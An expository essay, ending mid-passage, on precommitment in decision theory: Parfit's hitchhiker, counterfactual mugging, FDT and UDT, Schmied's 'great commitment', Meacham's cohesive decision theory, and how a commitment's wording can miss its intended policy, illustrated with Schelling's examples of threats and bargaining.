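# Reading a precommitment by what it was meant to say: commitments that specify themselves in decision theory

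## What is a precommitment, and how can its wording go wrong?

A precommitment is a step by which an agent fixes, or tries to fix, how it will act later. Examples include handing your car keys to a friend before a party and making a marriage vow. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants, and it is not obvious why a rational agent would ever need to precommit. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a dilemma. Committing to an act seems redundant if the agent will prefer it anyway when the time comes, but sticking to the commitment seems irrational if the agent will prefer something else. Andreou answers that some benefits of cooperation and self-control go only to agents who can commit to an option even though they prefer another.

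A precommitment's wording can also cause problems. The agent wants to commit to a policy, a full plan for what to do in every situation that might arise, but it usually produces only a sentence. The agent who makes the commitment (the author, usually an earlier self) chooses the sentence with a few situations in mind. The agent who has to act on it (the later self) may face a situation the author never imagined.

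### Why an agent gains by fixing its conduct

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver offers a ride into the city if the agent agrees to visit a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce the deal after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

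Once the traveller is in the city, she is safe and gains nothing by paying. If she always does what is best at the time, she will keep the money. She knows this while still in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her there.

For a rough calculation, suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about both honest and dishonest travellers. A traveller who would pay then expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Paying is still the better policy even if the driver's judgement is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

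It is tempting to reply that the traveller should simply decide, there in the desert, to pay. For someone who never acts against her own interest this does not work. She knows that payment will be against her interest on arrival, so she knows that she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what she knows she will not do. She has to be an agent who will pay before the driver looks at her. The driver is what decision theorists call a predictor, another party who forecasts the agent's conduct and acts on the forecast, and the whole gain comes through the forecast. (Commitments can also serve to make or resist threats, but a trade is the simpler case.)

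Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case in which the agent who pays does not even get a ride. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one who would have paid on tails. The agent hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails. Judged ex ante, that is, from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

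0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged ex post, with the coin lying there tails up, paying is a plain loss of $100. The hitchhiker who pays at least owes her life to being a payer. The agent who pays Omega has nothing to show for it and never will.

### Binding from outside and binding by resolve

An agent can hold itself to a policy by changing the world around it. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, calls this causal commitment and, following the social theorist Jon Elster, defines it as acting now so that one's later options are a proper subset of those one would otherwise have had. An agent can also attach a penalty to an option instead of removing it. Nesov suggests one for the mugging, in which the agent signs a contract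 with a third party and forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega the $100. Even an agent that doesn't care what would have happened had the coin landed the other way will then pay the $100, because refusing costs ten times as much.

But the agent in Nesov's case learns of the game too late to sign anything, and the traveller in the desert has no notary, so both have only their resolve. Verbeek's own Ulysses is an office worker who passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home. He expects to want to join his friends when they call to him, so he decides beforehand to wave and walk on. Nothing physical keeps him out of the bar. Verbeek explains how the decision still constrains him by drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of the role plans play for agents with little time and imperfect judgement. Once such agents settle on a plan, they stop considering certain options and tend not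 to reconsider the plan unless they get new information. Verbeek rejects a stronger view, which he attributes to Scott Shapiro, that a genuine decision makes the other option unavailable. If that were right, nobody who had really decided could fail to follow through, and deciding would always prevent weakness of will.

Philosophers disagree over whether an agent can rationally keep a resolution against its present preferences. Bratman, in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, grants that it is puzzling how this could be rational but explores two arguments that it is. Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for locks and penalties may be needlessly roundabout. Wolfgang Schwarz reserves the word "committing" for cases where the later self in effect becomes an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. According to the LessWrong forum's reference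 entry *Pre-Commitment* (2021), a commitment made in dealings with a predictor is good enough to win the prize if the predictor can read it, and good enough to bind if the agent follows through.

The two kinds of binding differ in what settles their content. A rope holds Ulysses to the mast regardless of how he now understands his orders. A penalty contract has a text, but the third party who collects the $1,000 decides whether the text covers the case, and the agent's own opinion of it changes little. Resolve has no rope and no collector. It works only because the later self remembers it and takes it to apply, so what it demands in practice is whatever the later self takes itself to have resolved. (Schwarz's automaton does not escape this, since it too needs an instruction that covers the case at hand.)

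Plans are also partial, as Verbeek stresses. Someone who plans to attend a conference has decided to go but will decide later which sessions to hear and what to wear. With a resolution like the hitchhiker's, the later self decides the details with $1,000 at stake, and so has a motive to find that the resolution does not quite cover the case.

### Four decision theories

How much resolve an agent needs depends on its decision theory. The two main theories are causal and evidential decision theory, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which is right.

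An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects. In Sjölander's notation, it maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the agent set the act to *a*. In the city, paying causes nothing good, so this agent keeps the money.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. It maximises E(U | A = *a*), the expected utility given that the act is *a*. It also keeps the money, because once it knows it is in the city, learning that it had paid would only mean learning that it had lost $1,000.

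Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, including through the forecasts of anyone who has modelled that function. An accurate model's forecast agrees with the agent's choice in much the same way that two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe agree on a sum. The FDT agent pays the driver, and in general such agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act".

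Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the first worked example is the counterfactual mugging. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing the relevant evidence, and follows that policy even after learning more. It therefore pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging.

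CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega, but both would have committed to paying if they had been offered the chance early enough. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) gives a different deadline for each. The CDT agent must get the chance before Omega examines it, because a later commitment can't influence the forecast. The EDT agent will commit at any point before it learns how the coin fell, on the usual assumption that it treats its own choice as correlated with the forecast. This is why the Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT as an account of what to commit to, not as a rival to CDT and EDT. However they are classified, FDT and UDT agents don't need a separate commitment for each case. They follow a description, roughly "whatever it would have been best to commit to", and still have to work out what it requires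 them to do.

### Words, wanted policy and best policy

In an invented example, the traveller resolves in the desert, "I will pay the driver in the city." The driver reads her face, believes her and drives her to the city. At the cash machine, he says he has to leave at once and asks her to take the $1,000 to his daughter, who lives around the corner.

As worded, the resolution is to pay the driver. On a literal reading, which ignores the purpose of the words, giving the money to the daughter does not fulfil it. Since the driver has gone, the traveller might even conclude that she can no longer keep her resolution, and go home with $1,000.

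The policy she wanted was to give up $1,000 for the ride, in whatever way the driver would accept as payment. She thought "the driver" because he was the one collecting the money in every situation she pictured. Under an intended reading, which applies the policy the author was trying to state, she goes around the corner to pay the daughter. A misstatement is a gap of this kind between the words of a commitment and the policy its author was trying to adopt.

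The best policy may match neither the traveller's words nor her intention. Suppose that the driver would have rescued anyone he expected to pay $600. The best policy was then to pay $600, and the amount she both stated and intended was $400 too high. Her mistake was a false belief about the driver, so better wording would not have fixed it. "Best" has to mean best ex ante, given how the driver actually forecasts and acts. Once she is in the city, she always does better by keeping all the money. If that were enough to show that paying was the wrong policy, no commitment of this sort could still hold after the rescue.

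The discussion under Nesov's post contains both kinds of gap. One commenter warns that the right commitment is to give $100 in exactly the situation described, not "to anyone who asks". The looser wording would require giving money to any stranger who told a story about a coin. Another commenter imagines a predictor called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's sums, paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only while *p* is below about 33%. Someone who misjudges *p* can therefore word a commitment exactly as intended and still commit to the worse policy.

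Such gaps appear in real commitments. *My Marriage Vows* (Kosoy, 2021) includes a vow never to withhold information that the spouse "would in hindsight prefer to know". A reader raised the case of a kidnapper who tortures the spouse until the spouse telephones to ask for passwords. At that moment the spouse certainly prefers to know. Kosoy tentatively answered that the phrase refers to policies, so the vow covers information only if the spouse, judging by expected utility from before the events, would prefer a policy of revealing it to a policy of withholding it. This reading protects the couple from the exploit by giving up the plain meaning of "in hindsight".

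In the hitchhiker's case, the choice of reading matters before anyone reaches the city, because the driver forecasts what the traveller will do, not what wording she has in mind. If he already intends the money for his daughter, and can see that the traveller will keep it because she committed only to paying "the driver", he will treat her as a non-payer, and her expected loss is $990,000. This is a reason to follow the intended reading. But a later self who is allowed to go by what she meant can also persuade herself that she meant to pay less, and a driver who foresees that will not stop for her either. At the cash machine, with the driver gone and the money in her hand, the traveller has to decide whether she is bound by the words she used or by the policy she was trying to state.

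## What is a commitment that specifies itself?

The traveller at the cash machine is in difficulty because she named a payee. In the desert, she could instead have resolved to do whatever it would have been best to commit herself to doing, and worked out later what that was. That resolution mentions no driver and no sum. When the driver asks her to take the money to his daughter, she considers which policy would have served her best in the desert. She sees that he would have driven past anyone likely to treat his absence as an excuse not to pay, so she takes the $1,000 around the corner to his daughter.

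A commitment that gets its content from such a description can be called a "self-specifying commitment". This is a descriptive label, not an established term, and the writers who have proposed such commitments use their own names for them.

### From a slogan to the "great commitment"

The idea has circulated on internet forums as a slogan of uncertain origin. In *Decision theory question*, an undated forum thread, someone remembers reading "Act in accordance with the precommittment you wish you had made" but can't recall where, or which theory it summarized. One reply, from a reader who disclaims any expertise, attributes it to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Another offers a similar slogan for UDT: "Find the strategy that gives the best payoff, then follow that strategy." Nobody in the thread provides the original text. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style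 decision theory as “commitment theory”*, finds the clearest version in a 2019 text by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who write that a UDT agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

These wordings can give different answers. Suppose the agent in Nesov's game has just heard that the coin landed tails. She now wishes she had committed to refusing, because on tails that commitment would have saved her $100 and cost her nothing. Before the toss, however, she would have committed to paying. The remembered slogan gives the updateless answer only if she forms her wish from her point of view before the toss, and its wording leaves that condition out.

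The person who remembered the slogan also spoke of a "fully general precommitment" as an intuitive way to explain how an agent could improve on CDT. Commitments made case by case are narrower. For example, the contract Nesov suggests, with its $1,000 forfeit, covers only refusing Omega, and only someone who has already thought of Omega can sign it. A general precommitment applies to Omega, the driver, and predictors its author never imagined.

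Schmied, whose post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for making such a commitment on the spot, starting with a case of blackmail. Omega knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Anyone who can commit beforehand to not paying should do so, because Omega will then never threaten them. Many situations are like this, and Schmied proposes to deal with them all at once by committing now to "always doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to". Schmied calls this the "great commitment" and invites readers to make it together on the count of three. Schmied grants that nobody yet knows exactly what "good to have precommitted to" means, but adds that "we can figure out the details later", and calls the work of figuring them out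 commitment theory.

An agent adopts a self-specifying commitment first, and somebody gives it content afterwards. In Schmied's telling of the hitchhiker case, the traveller stands at the cash machine and reasons that she "probably" would have committed to paying, since otherwise nobody would have saved her, and then "I guess this is covered by the great commitment". Both hedges are apt, because she is working out what her commitment covers after the rescue, whereas someone making an ordinary commitment does this beforehand.

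Whether a person can bind herself this way is partly a question of psychology. Schmied compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, which often works even though you don't feel like it in the morning, and describes the great commitment as a lasting sense of loyalty to one's past self. Some readers took the countdown seriously enough to be alarmed. One reported that part of their mind had started trying to make the commitment while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. Another asked, "did i just precommit to always saying $9 in a $10 ultimatum game?" In that game, one player proposes how to split the money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A reputation for insisting on $9 is valuable against a partner who foresees it and gives way, but worthless against a partner with the same reputation. The reader therefore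 can't tell what they have committed to without knowing more about the partners they will meet, and the countdown included no information about them.

### What the description saves and what it costs

Someone who makes this kind of commitment needs no list of cases. Schmied argues that dispositions, rules and plans are leaky approximations to it. People form them with certain situations in mind, and they fail in situations that nobody took into account. Someone who has made the great commitment works out in each new situation what it would have been right to commit to. The traveller's resolution to pay "the driver" is a leaky rule because it fails in the daughter's case.

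The price is that the commitment is only as definite as the phrase "would have been good". This matters to the author long before her later self has to act, because the driver must now forecast how she will fill in the phrase once she is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will talk herself into a reading on which she owes nothing. With the figures used earlier, a traveller who will pay expects to lose $10,990 and one who won't pay expects to lose $990,000, so her expected loss is

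0.9 × $10,990 + 0.1 × $990,000 = $108,891.

That is about ten times her expected loss if she were certain to read the commitment as requiring payment. A vague commitment can lead to large losses even if the later self reads it correctly nine times out of ten.

### Meacham's rule

The most exact statement of the idea is in an academic philosophy paper, Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), from the same year as Nesov's and Wei Dai's posts. It starts from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve in turn within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her makes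 her slightly better off. She therefore takes them all and ends with −9. If she could have bound herself at the start, she would have committed to accepting some finite number of pieces and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that standard decision theory is not to blame, since Eve's trouble comes only from her inability to bind herself. Meacham rejects this excuse. It might be a good one if no decision rule could save an agent who can't bind herself, but such a rule is easy to state. Under it, the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act if she could have.

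Standard decision theory ranks acts by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w).

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The agent's credences *cr* are her degrees of belief, and u(w) is how much she values *w*. The expression cr(w : a) is a deliberate placeholder. An evidential decision theorist reads it as the agent's credence in *w* conditional on her doing *a*, and a causal decision theorist reads it as her credence that *w* would come about if she did *a*.

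Meacham ranks whole policies instead. A decision problem, in his terms, is a package of three things: the agent's credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy, CS, is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem. The "committal expected utility" of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i),

where the w_i are again the possible worlds, *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences and *iu* for her initial utilities. In the term ic(w_i : CS), the supposition is that the agent acts in accordance with the strategy, and the colon is open to the same evidential and causal readings as before. Having found the strategy with the highest value, the agent performs the act that it assigns to the decision problem she is now in. Meacham's draft calls this committal decision theory. In the published version it is cohesive decision theory, the name by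 which Schmied discusses it, describing the paper's footnote 34 as a prescient early treatment of updatelessness.

Meacham does not discuss the counterfactual mugging, but the rule applies to it directly. The agent is sure that the coin has landed tails, values money in proportion to its amount, and can pay $100 or refuse. Consider two strategies, PAY and REFUSE, that differ only in what they assign to this decision problem. Let *q* be her initial credence that Omega will one day play the game with her. If Omega never comes, the strategies do equally well. If it comes, and its forecast matches her strategy, paying has the $4,950 advantage worked out earlier, so

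CoEU(PAY) − CoEU(REFUSE) = q × $4,950.

The difference is positive for any *q* above zero, so she pays, however improbable she would once have thought such a visit. But her initial credence in meeting No-mega, who rewards refusers, can still make refusing the better strategy. Knowing that she is now dealing with Omega doesn't change this, because the strategies are ranked by the credences she had before she learned it.

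She still takes into account what she has learned. Her present credences are part of the decision problem, so an agent who trusts Omega faces a different problem from one who has found out that the stranger is a fraud, and the best strategy can be for the first to pay and the second to refuse. Her evidence determines which part of the strategy applies to her, but not which strategy is best.

The agent also doesn't need to have committed herself to anything, because the commitment the rule refers to is purely hypothetical. Meacham points out that the rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier plan, unlike proposals by Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

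### What someone still has to supply

Each symbol in the formula stands for a detail that "whatever it would have been best to commit to" leaves unspecified, and specifying these details differently leads to different acts.

Somebody's credences have to be used for *ic*, and Meacham describes three ways of choosing them. The first is to read "initial credences" literally and use the agent's first credences, which for a human are presumably an infant's. The second is to use her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone's ur-priors are the same, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. The third, suggested by Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, which would turn the rule into an "ideal observer theory" of prudence.

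People who ask what they would have committed to usually have none of these in mind. They mean what would have been best given what they believed at the time. But "would have been best" can also be judged by someone else's beliefs, and the difference can be worth money. The best policy was to pay $1,000 given what the traveller believed in the desert, but $600 given the beliefs of an observer who knew that the driver would settle for that amount.

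The answer can also reverse depending on when the commitment is judged, as in a betting example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. An EDT agent who hears that she will win bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather lose $1 than $2. Over the ten games she expects to lose $7. Judged from before the announcements, the best policy is to bet on the Yankees every time, with an expected gain of $7. So "whatever it would have been best to commit to" means betting on the Yankees if the agent judges from before the announcement, and betting on the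 Red Sox if she judges from just after it.

A commitment to the best policy also assumes a set of policies to choose from. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's case Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and will be waiting there. The man has almost no chance of escaping if he can only choose a city, but a 50% chance if he can also let a coin decide and Death can't foresee the toss. A later self asking what would have been best may answer "toss the coin", even though the man had no coin or lacked the willpower to obey it. Meacham holds, in a related argument, that adding random acts to the options replaces the original decision problem with a different one.

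Willpower is also a problem for Meacham's own rule. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink. Under the rule she should go to the bar, because the formula rates a strategy by assuming she follows all of it. Meacham lists this among the rule's counterintuitive consequences. Someone who commits to "whatever it would have been best to commit to" needs to say whether that means best if kept, or best given how likely she is to keep it.

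The colon in ic(w : CS) stands for an account of what a policy brings about. The calculation for the mugging assumed that Omega's forecast matches the agent's strategy. A causal decision theorist accepts that assumption only if the strategy can influence the forecast. Suppose that Omega made its forecast before the agent was born, and let *h* be her initial credence that it forecast payment. On the causal reading, *h* is the same for both strategies. PAY has an expected value of 0.5 × h × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $50 less than REFUSE at 0.5 × h × $10,000, so the causal version of the rule favours refusing. On the evidential reading, acting on PAY is evidence about what Omega forecast, and the agent pays as before.

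FDT fills in the colon by supposing that the function behind the agent's choice has one output or another. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the LessWrong user jessicata (2026) objects that a function has only one output, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. Using the false ones requires facts about what would be true if a computation returned a result that it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares regard working out such dependences as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. jessicata goes further and argues that the facts do not exist, which would leave FDT without a definite meaning. The argument concerns one formula in the FDT paper and explicitly excludes UDT. It also does not apply to the evidential version of Meacham's rule, since conditional credences do not require such facts. But an author who meant "best" in FDT's sense may have used a description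 that picks out nothing.

The last case concerns values. Meacham, discussing a different point, mentions an agent who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later only about money. If she follows the rule as it stands, with *iu* in the formula, she spends the rest of her life promoting happiness she no longer cares about.

The draft also contains a variant, marked with a star, under which she does not:

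CoEU*(CS) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) · Σ_j ic_i(w_j : CS) · u(w_j).

The utilities *u* are now her present ones. The rule still uses her initial credences, but she no longer has to know what they were. Each ic_i is a hypothesis about them, and cr(ic_i) is her present credence in that hypothesis. She works out what a strategy would be worth given each possible set of initial credences, then averages the results, weighting each by cr(ic_i). Meacham wants a rule that, like standard decision theory, depends only on the agent's current credences and utilities.

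Suppose the agent facing Omega can't remember how seriously she used to take No-mega. She may have given it a 10% chance of being the predictor she would meet, in which case paying beats refusing by $3,455, or a 50% chance, in which case refusing beats paying by $2,525. If her overall chance of meeting one predictor or the other was the same in both cases, the starred rule favours paying as long as she is more than about 42% confident that she used to give No-mega 10%. Someone who has made a self-specifying commitment is often in this position, since she has to reconstruct what her earlier self believed and may have only a rough idea.

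### Why should initial credences count?

When Meacham presented the rule, several people asked why an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her initial credences and not by her current ones. He replies that this question is hard to state without begging it. If "reasonable" means what maximises expected utility by the agent's current credences, the objector has assumed that standard decision theory is correct. If it means what committal decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory already does what is reasonable given her current credences, because those credences are part of the decision problem the strategy responds to. The objector might instead be asking why anyone should believe the committal rule is right. Meacham answers that it is right to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions, and that it does better than standard decision theory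 in several cases, including Eve's.

The reply answers the charge that the rule is incoherent, but as a defence of the rule it depends entirely on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions conflict. Meacham concedes that intuition goes against the rule in a version of Newcomb's problem, as well as in the case of the alcoholic. In the original problem, a predictor offers the agent two boxes, one of which always holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the boxes are transparent. An agent who follows the evidential form of Meacham's rule leaves the $1,000 behind in this version too, although she can see what both boxes contain.

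Eve can expect to be better off for following the rule from any point in the sequence of offers, provided she considers the sequence as a whole. The agent who sees the $1,000,000 in its transparent box can't become richer by leaving the $1,000, and her reason for leaving it has to come from a standpoint she no longer occupies. This difference may explain why intuition favours the rule more in Eve's case. Calling the earlier standpoint "initial" does not explain why it should have authority over the agent. If someone has actually made a commitment, the fact that she bound herself is at least a possible explanation.

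### The date on the commitment

Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically" good because it must be good to commit to the acts that it would have been good to have committed to. But this runs together committing now and having committed earlier. The earlier commitment might have been good only because of opportunities that have since passed, which a commitment made now can't use.

According to *Pre-Commitment*, people who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem typically agree that one could have secured the million by committing before the prediction, but hold that afterwards it is too late. Suppose a CDT agent makes the great commitment on a Monday. One predictor filled its boxes on Sunday, and another will make its prediction on Tuesday. Committing to take one box from Tuesday's predictor will influence the prediction and gain her about $999,000. Making the same commitment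 towards Sunday's predictor can't change what is in the boxes, and it costs her $1,000. By CDT's standard, then, her best commitment on Monday is to take one box from Tuesday's predictor and both from Sunday's. If Sunday's predictor was accurate, it foresaw this and left the large box empty. Meacham gives the extreme case, in which the prediction was made before the agent was born, so no commitment of hers could have influenced it.

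Forum writers call the agent that results from such a commitment "Son-of-CDT", and it is not an updateless agent. Starting from EDT changes which cases the commitment covers but still leaves some out, as in the counterfactual mugging. An EDT author has reason to include Sunday's predictor unless she has already looked into its box and found it empty, because she would then be committing to go home with nothing. A fully updateless agent would disregard even what she had learned before Monday.

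Schmied treats the choice between CDT and EDT as separate from the choice between updateless and ordinary reasoning, and assigns only the second to commitment theory. But when a real author makes a commitment on a particular day, the two choices are linked, because the decision theory she starts with determines how far back she has reason to make her commitment reach. If "whatever it would have been best to commit to" means best by her own judgment on that day, she commits to something narrower than full updatelessness. If it means best from some earlier or more ignorant standpoint, it may be what she wanted to say, but the argument that adopting it is tautologically good no longer applies.

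Schmied answers that human beings face practically no such problem, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. The date would matter only if an earlier predictor had distinguished people who would later make the great commitment from people who would adopt FDT, and the two are so alike that such a predictor is hard to imagine. If Sunday's forecast was too crude to distinguish the two kinds of agent, it doesn't depend on which kind she is. An FDT agent would then presumably take both boxes as well, so the narrow and the wide commitment would require the same act.

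For a time Schmied allowed one exception, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent has reason to cooperate with similar agents too far away for it ever to affect, because its choice is evidence about theirs. Schmied withdrew the exception after a commenter pointed out that EDT recommends such cooperation without appealing to earlier commitments. Another commenter then observed that an agent who set aside enough of what it had learned would no longer know that its values were common in the universe, and might therefore give more weight to the values of others. Schmied accepted this, so how updateless an agent is can still affect what the cooperation requires of it.

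The answer also depends on who has been making predictions. It doesn't help an agent whom an accurate predictor examined last week, because she needs to know whether her commitment covers predictions made before Monday.

### Whether commitment is separate from rationality

Schmied separates decision theory, which concerns which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which concerns how we should "force our future selves to be irrational". The division is meant to make the conclusions easier to accept. Someone who believes that paying Omega is irrational can keep that belief and still pay because she is committed. In this respect Schmied prefers the great commitment to Meacham's rule. The two seem to recommend the same acts, given the same account of what a policy brings about, but on Meacham's rule those acts are rational.

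In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that this concedes too much. Dai argues that what "rational" means is part of the question of what we should do. Dai sees no sense in accepting that we should make our future selves irrational before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account, in which an agent does what is rational at all times. Dai considers finding such an account a core goal of this kind of decision theory. Dai expects Schmied's presentation to win more agreement in the short run but cause more conceptual confusion later.

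Schmied replies that rationality could have two facets, and that decision theorists already work with both when they combine either CDT or EDT with either updateless or ordinary reasoning. The two sides are closer than the exchange might suggest, since Schmied recommends the framing for conversations with sceptics but says that it ultimately fails. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, Schmied presents commitment theory as an uncontroversial starting point and announces an argument for the metaphysical claims that the full view requires.

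The disagreement affects whether a self-specifying commitment has any wording to get wrong. If Dai's unified account is possible, the agent facing Omega pays because paying is rational, and she needs no author or sentence to interpret. The same is true if she follows Meacham's rule, since neither the account nor the rule depends on anything she once resolved. But a person who has made the great commitment adopted a particular phrase before anyone had worked out what it covered, so when Omega asks for the $100, she has to decide what she committed herself to.

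## In what ways can literal wording miss the intended policy?

An agent working out what she committed to starts from the words she used, which can be a poor guide in four ways. A key word may be vague. The words may cover a case they should not, or omit a case they should cover. Or they may state exactly the policy she had in mind, but she had miscalculated which policy was best.

### Four failures

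In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and threats, Schelling (1980) considers a donor government that wants to stop a recipient from misusing foreign aid. Suppose the donor commits to ending the aid if the misuse becomes "serious", and the recipient then diverts 5% of the money. Nobody can say whether that is serious, and because ending the aid would hurt both sides, the donor has a motive to decide that it isn't. Schelling warns that it may be impossible to define such a threshold clearly enough to persuade anyone. He suggests cutting the aid a little for each small misuse, so that nobody has to identify a threshold.

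A commitment's author can also draw an arbitrary line, but the wording may then cover the wrong cases. An employer can't watch whether staff keep a promise not to steal, so, as Schelling notes, the two sides may agree to treat a specified loss of inventory as evidence of theft. Suppose an employer commits to dismissing the night staff whenever more than $1,000 of stock is missing, and a burst pipe washes away $5,000 of it. Read literally, the commitment requires the employer to dismiss the staff, even though its purpose was to discourage theft and dismissing people over a flood does nothing to achieve that.

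Other people can deliberately exploit an omission in the wording. Suppose a country has committed itself to war if its rival invades an island. The rival builds a weather station there, then sends guards to protect it, then builds barracks for the guards. As Schelling describes this tactic, someone who can divide an act into small steps may never supply the dramatic event that would trigger the response. The author of the commitment can extend the wording to cover the early steps, but may then cover too much. If a man means to kick a dog, Schelling would punish him for each step he takes towards it, but applied literally, that rule also covers a man who walks over to stroke the dog.

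The last failure appears in the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 forum post by Yudkowsky. His example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. Constant cooperation earns each player 12 points, and constant betrayal earns each 8. A commenter supposes that one player considers 12 points each to be fair, while the other insists on a bargain that gives them 11 and 13. The commenter suggests that the first player accept this bargain with 80% probability. The second player then expects

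0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12,

exactly what the fair bargain would have brought, and so has no incentive to demand more than a fair share.

But the second player also has no incentive to refrain from demanding more. Each time she demands more, the first player expects 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4 points instead of 12. Accepting with 79% probability would have fixed this, because the second player would then expect only 11.95 points from demanding more. A first player who had committed to the 80% rule could not appeal to what she meant, because she meant 80%. She is in the same position as the traveller who intended to pay $1,000 to a driver who would have settled for $600.

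### What counts as a threat?

"Never give in to threats" is a popular rule among people who think about precommitment, and it can fail in all of these ways. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the rule may appeal to people because giving in encourages others to extort you as well, whereas successful bargaining does not encourage anyone to harm you. For example, the blackmailing Omega leaves alone anyone who is sure to refuse.

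In a forum debate about the rule, one participant stated it roughly as follows: if someone credibly demands that you do X, and will otherwise do Y to you, don't do X. A bank's reminder about a mortgage payment fits this description, with paying as X and repossession as Y. A homeowner who applied the rule literally would stop paying and lose the house.

The rule therefore needs a definition of "threat" that includes Omega's demand and excludes the bank's. In the debate, a demand counts as a threat only if whoever makes it would be worse off following through than if they had never made it. Omega's demand qualifies because publishing the secret would leave Omega slightly worse off and bring it no benefit. Someone who would gain by following through is only announcing what is in their interest anyway, and the listener is better off for knowing.

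Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, draws a similar line between threats that are persuasive in themselves and threats that commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had deliberated over whether that was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over the attack on Poland was a commitment of the second kind.

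The forum's definition of a threat compares carrying it out with never having made it, while a common definition in game theory compares carrying it out with backing down. Suppose that publishing a secret would cost a blackmailer $10, but he has boasted about his plan and would lose $50 worth of standing by backing down. Publishing is now the better option by $40, so he is no longer making a threat under the common definition. He still is under the forum's definition, because he would be $10 better off if he had never started. Under the common definition, any blackmailer could get around the rule by binding himself first. For the same reason, when an agent had altered its own preferences or sent a messenger with no authority to negotiate, participants in the debate asked what the original agent stood to gain.

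### Mortgages, taxes and bandits

The bank passes the test as long as the house is worth something, because selling it after the borrower stops paying recovers some of the loan. The bank would repossess even if no other borrower heard about it, so its demand is not a threat and the homeowner should pay.

Now suppose the house has become worthless, and the bank can only sue, which would cost more than it could recover. Under the definition, the bank's demand is now a threat, so the borrower should refuse to pay. That can't be what the author of the rule wanted. Schelling points out that a company's "right" to be sued is what enables it to borrow. The right looks like a liability once a suit arises, but the company needed it to do business in the first place. Lenders would not lend to a borrower they expected to refuse payment whenever suing would cost them more than they could recover, just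 as the driver leaves a non-payer in the desert.

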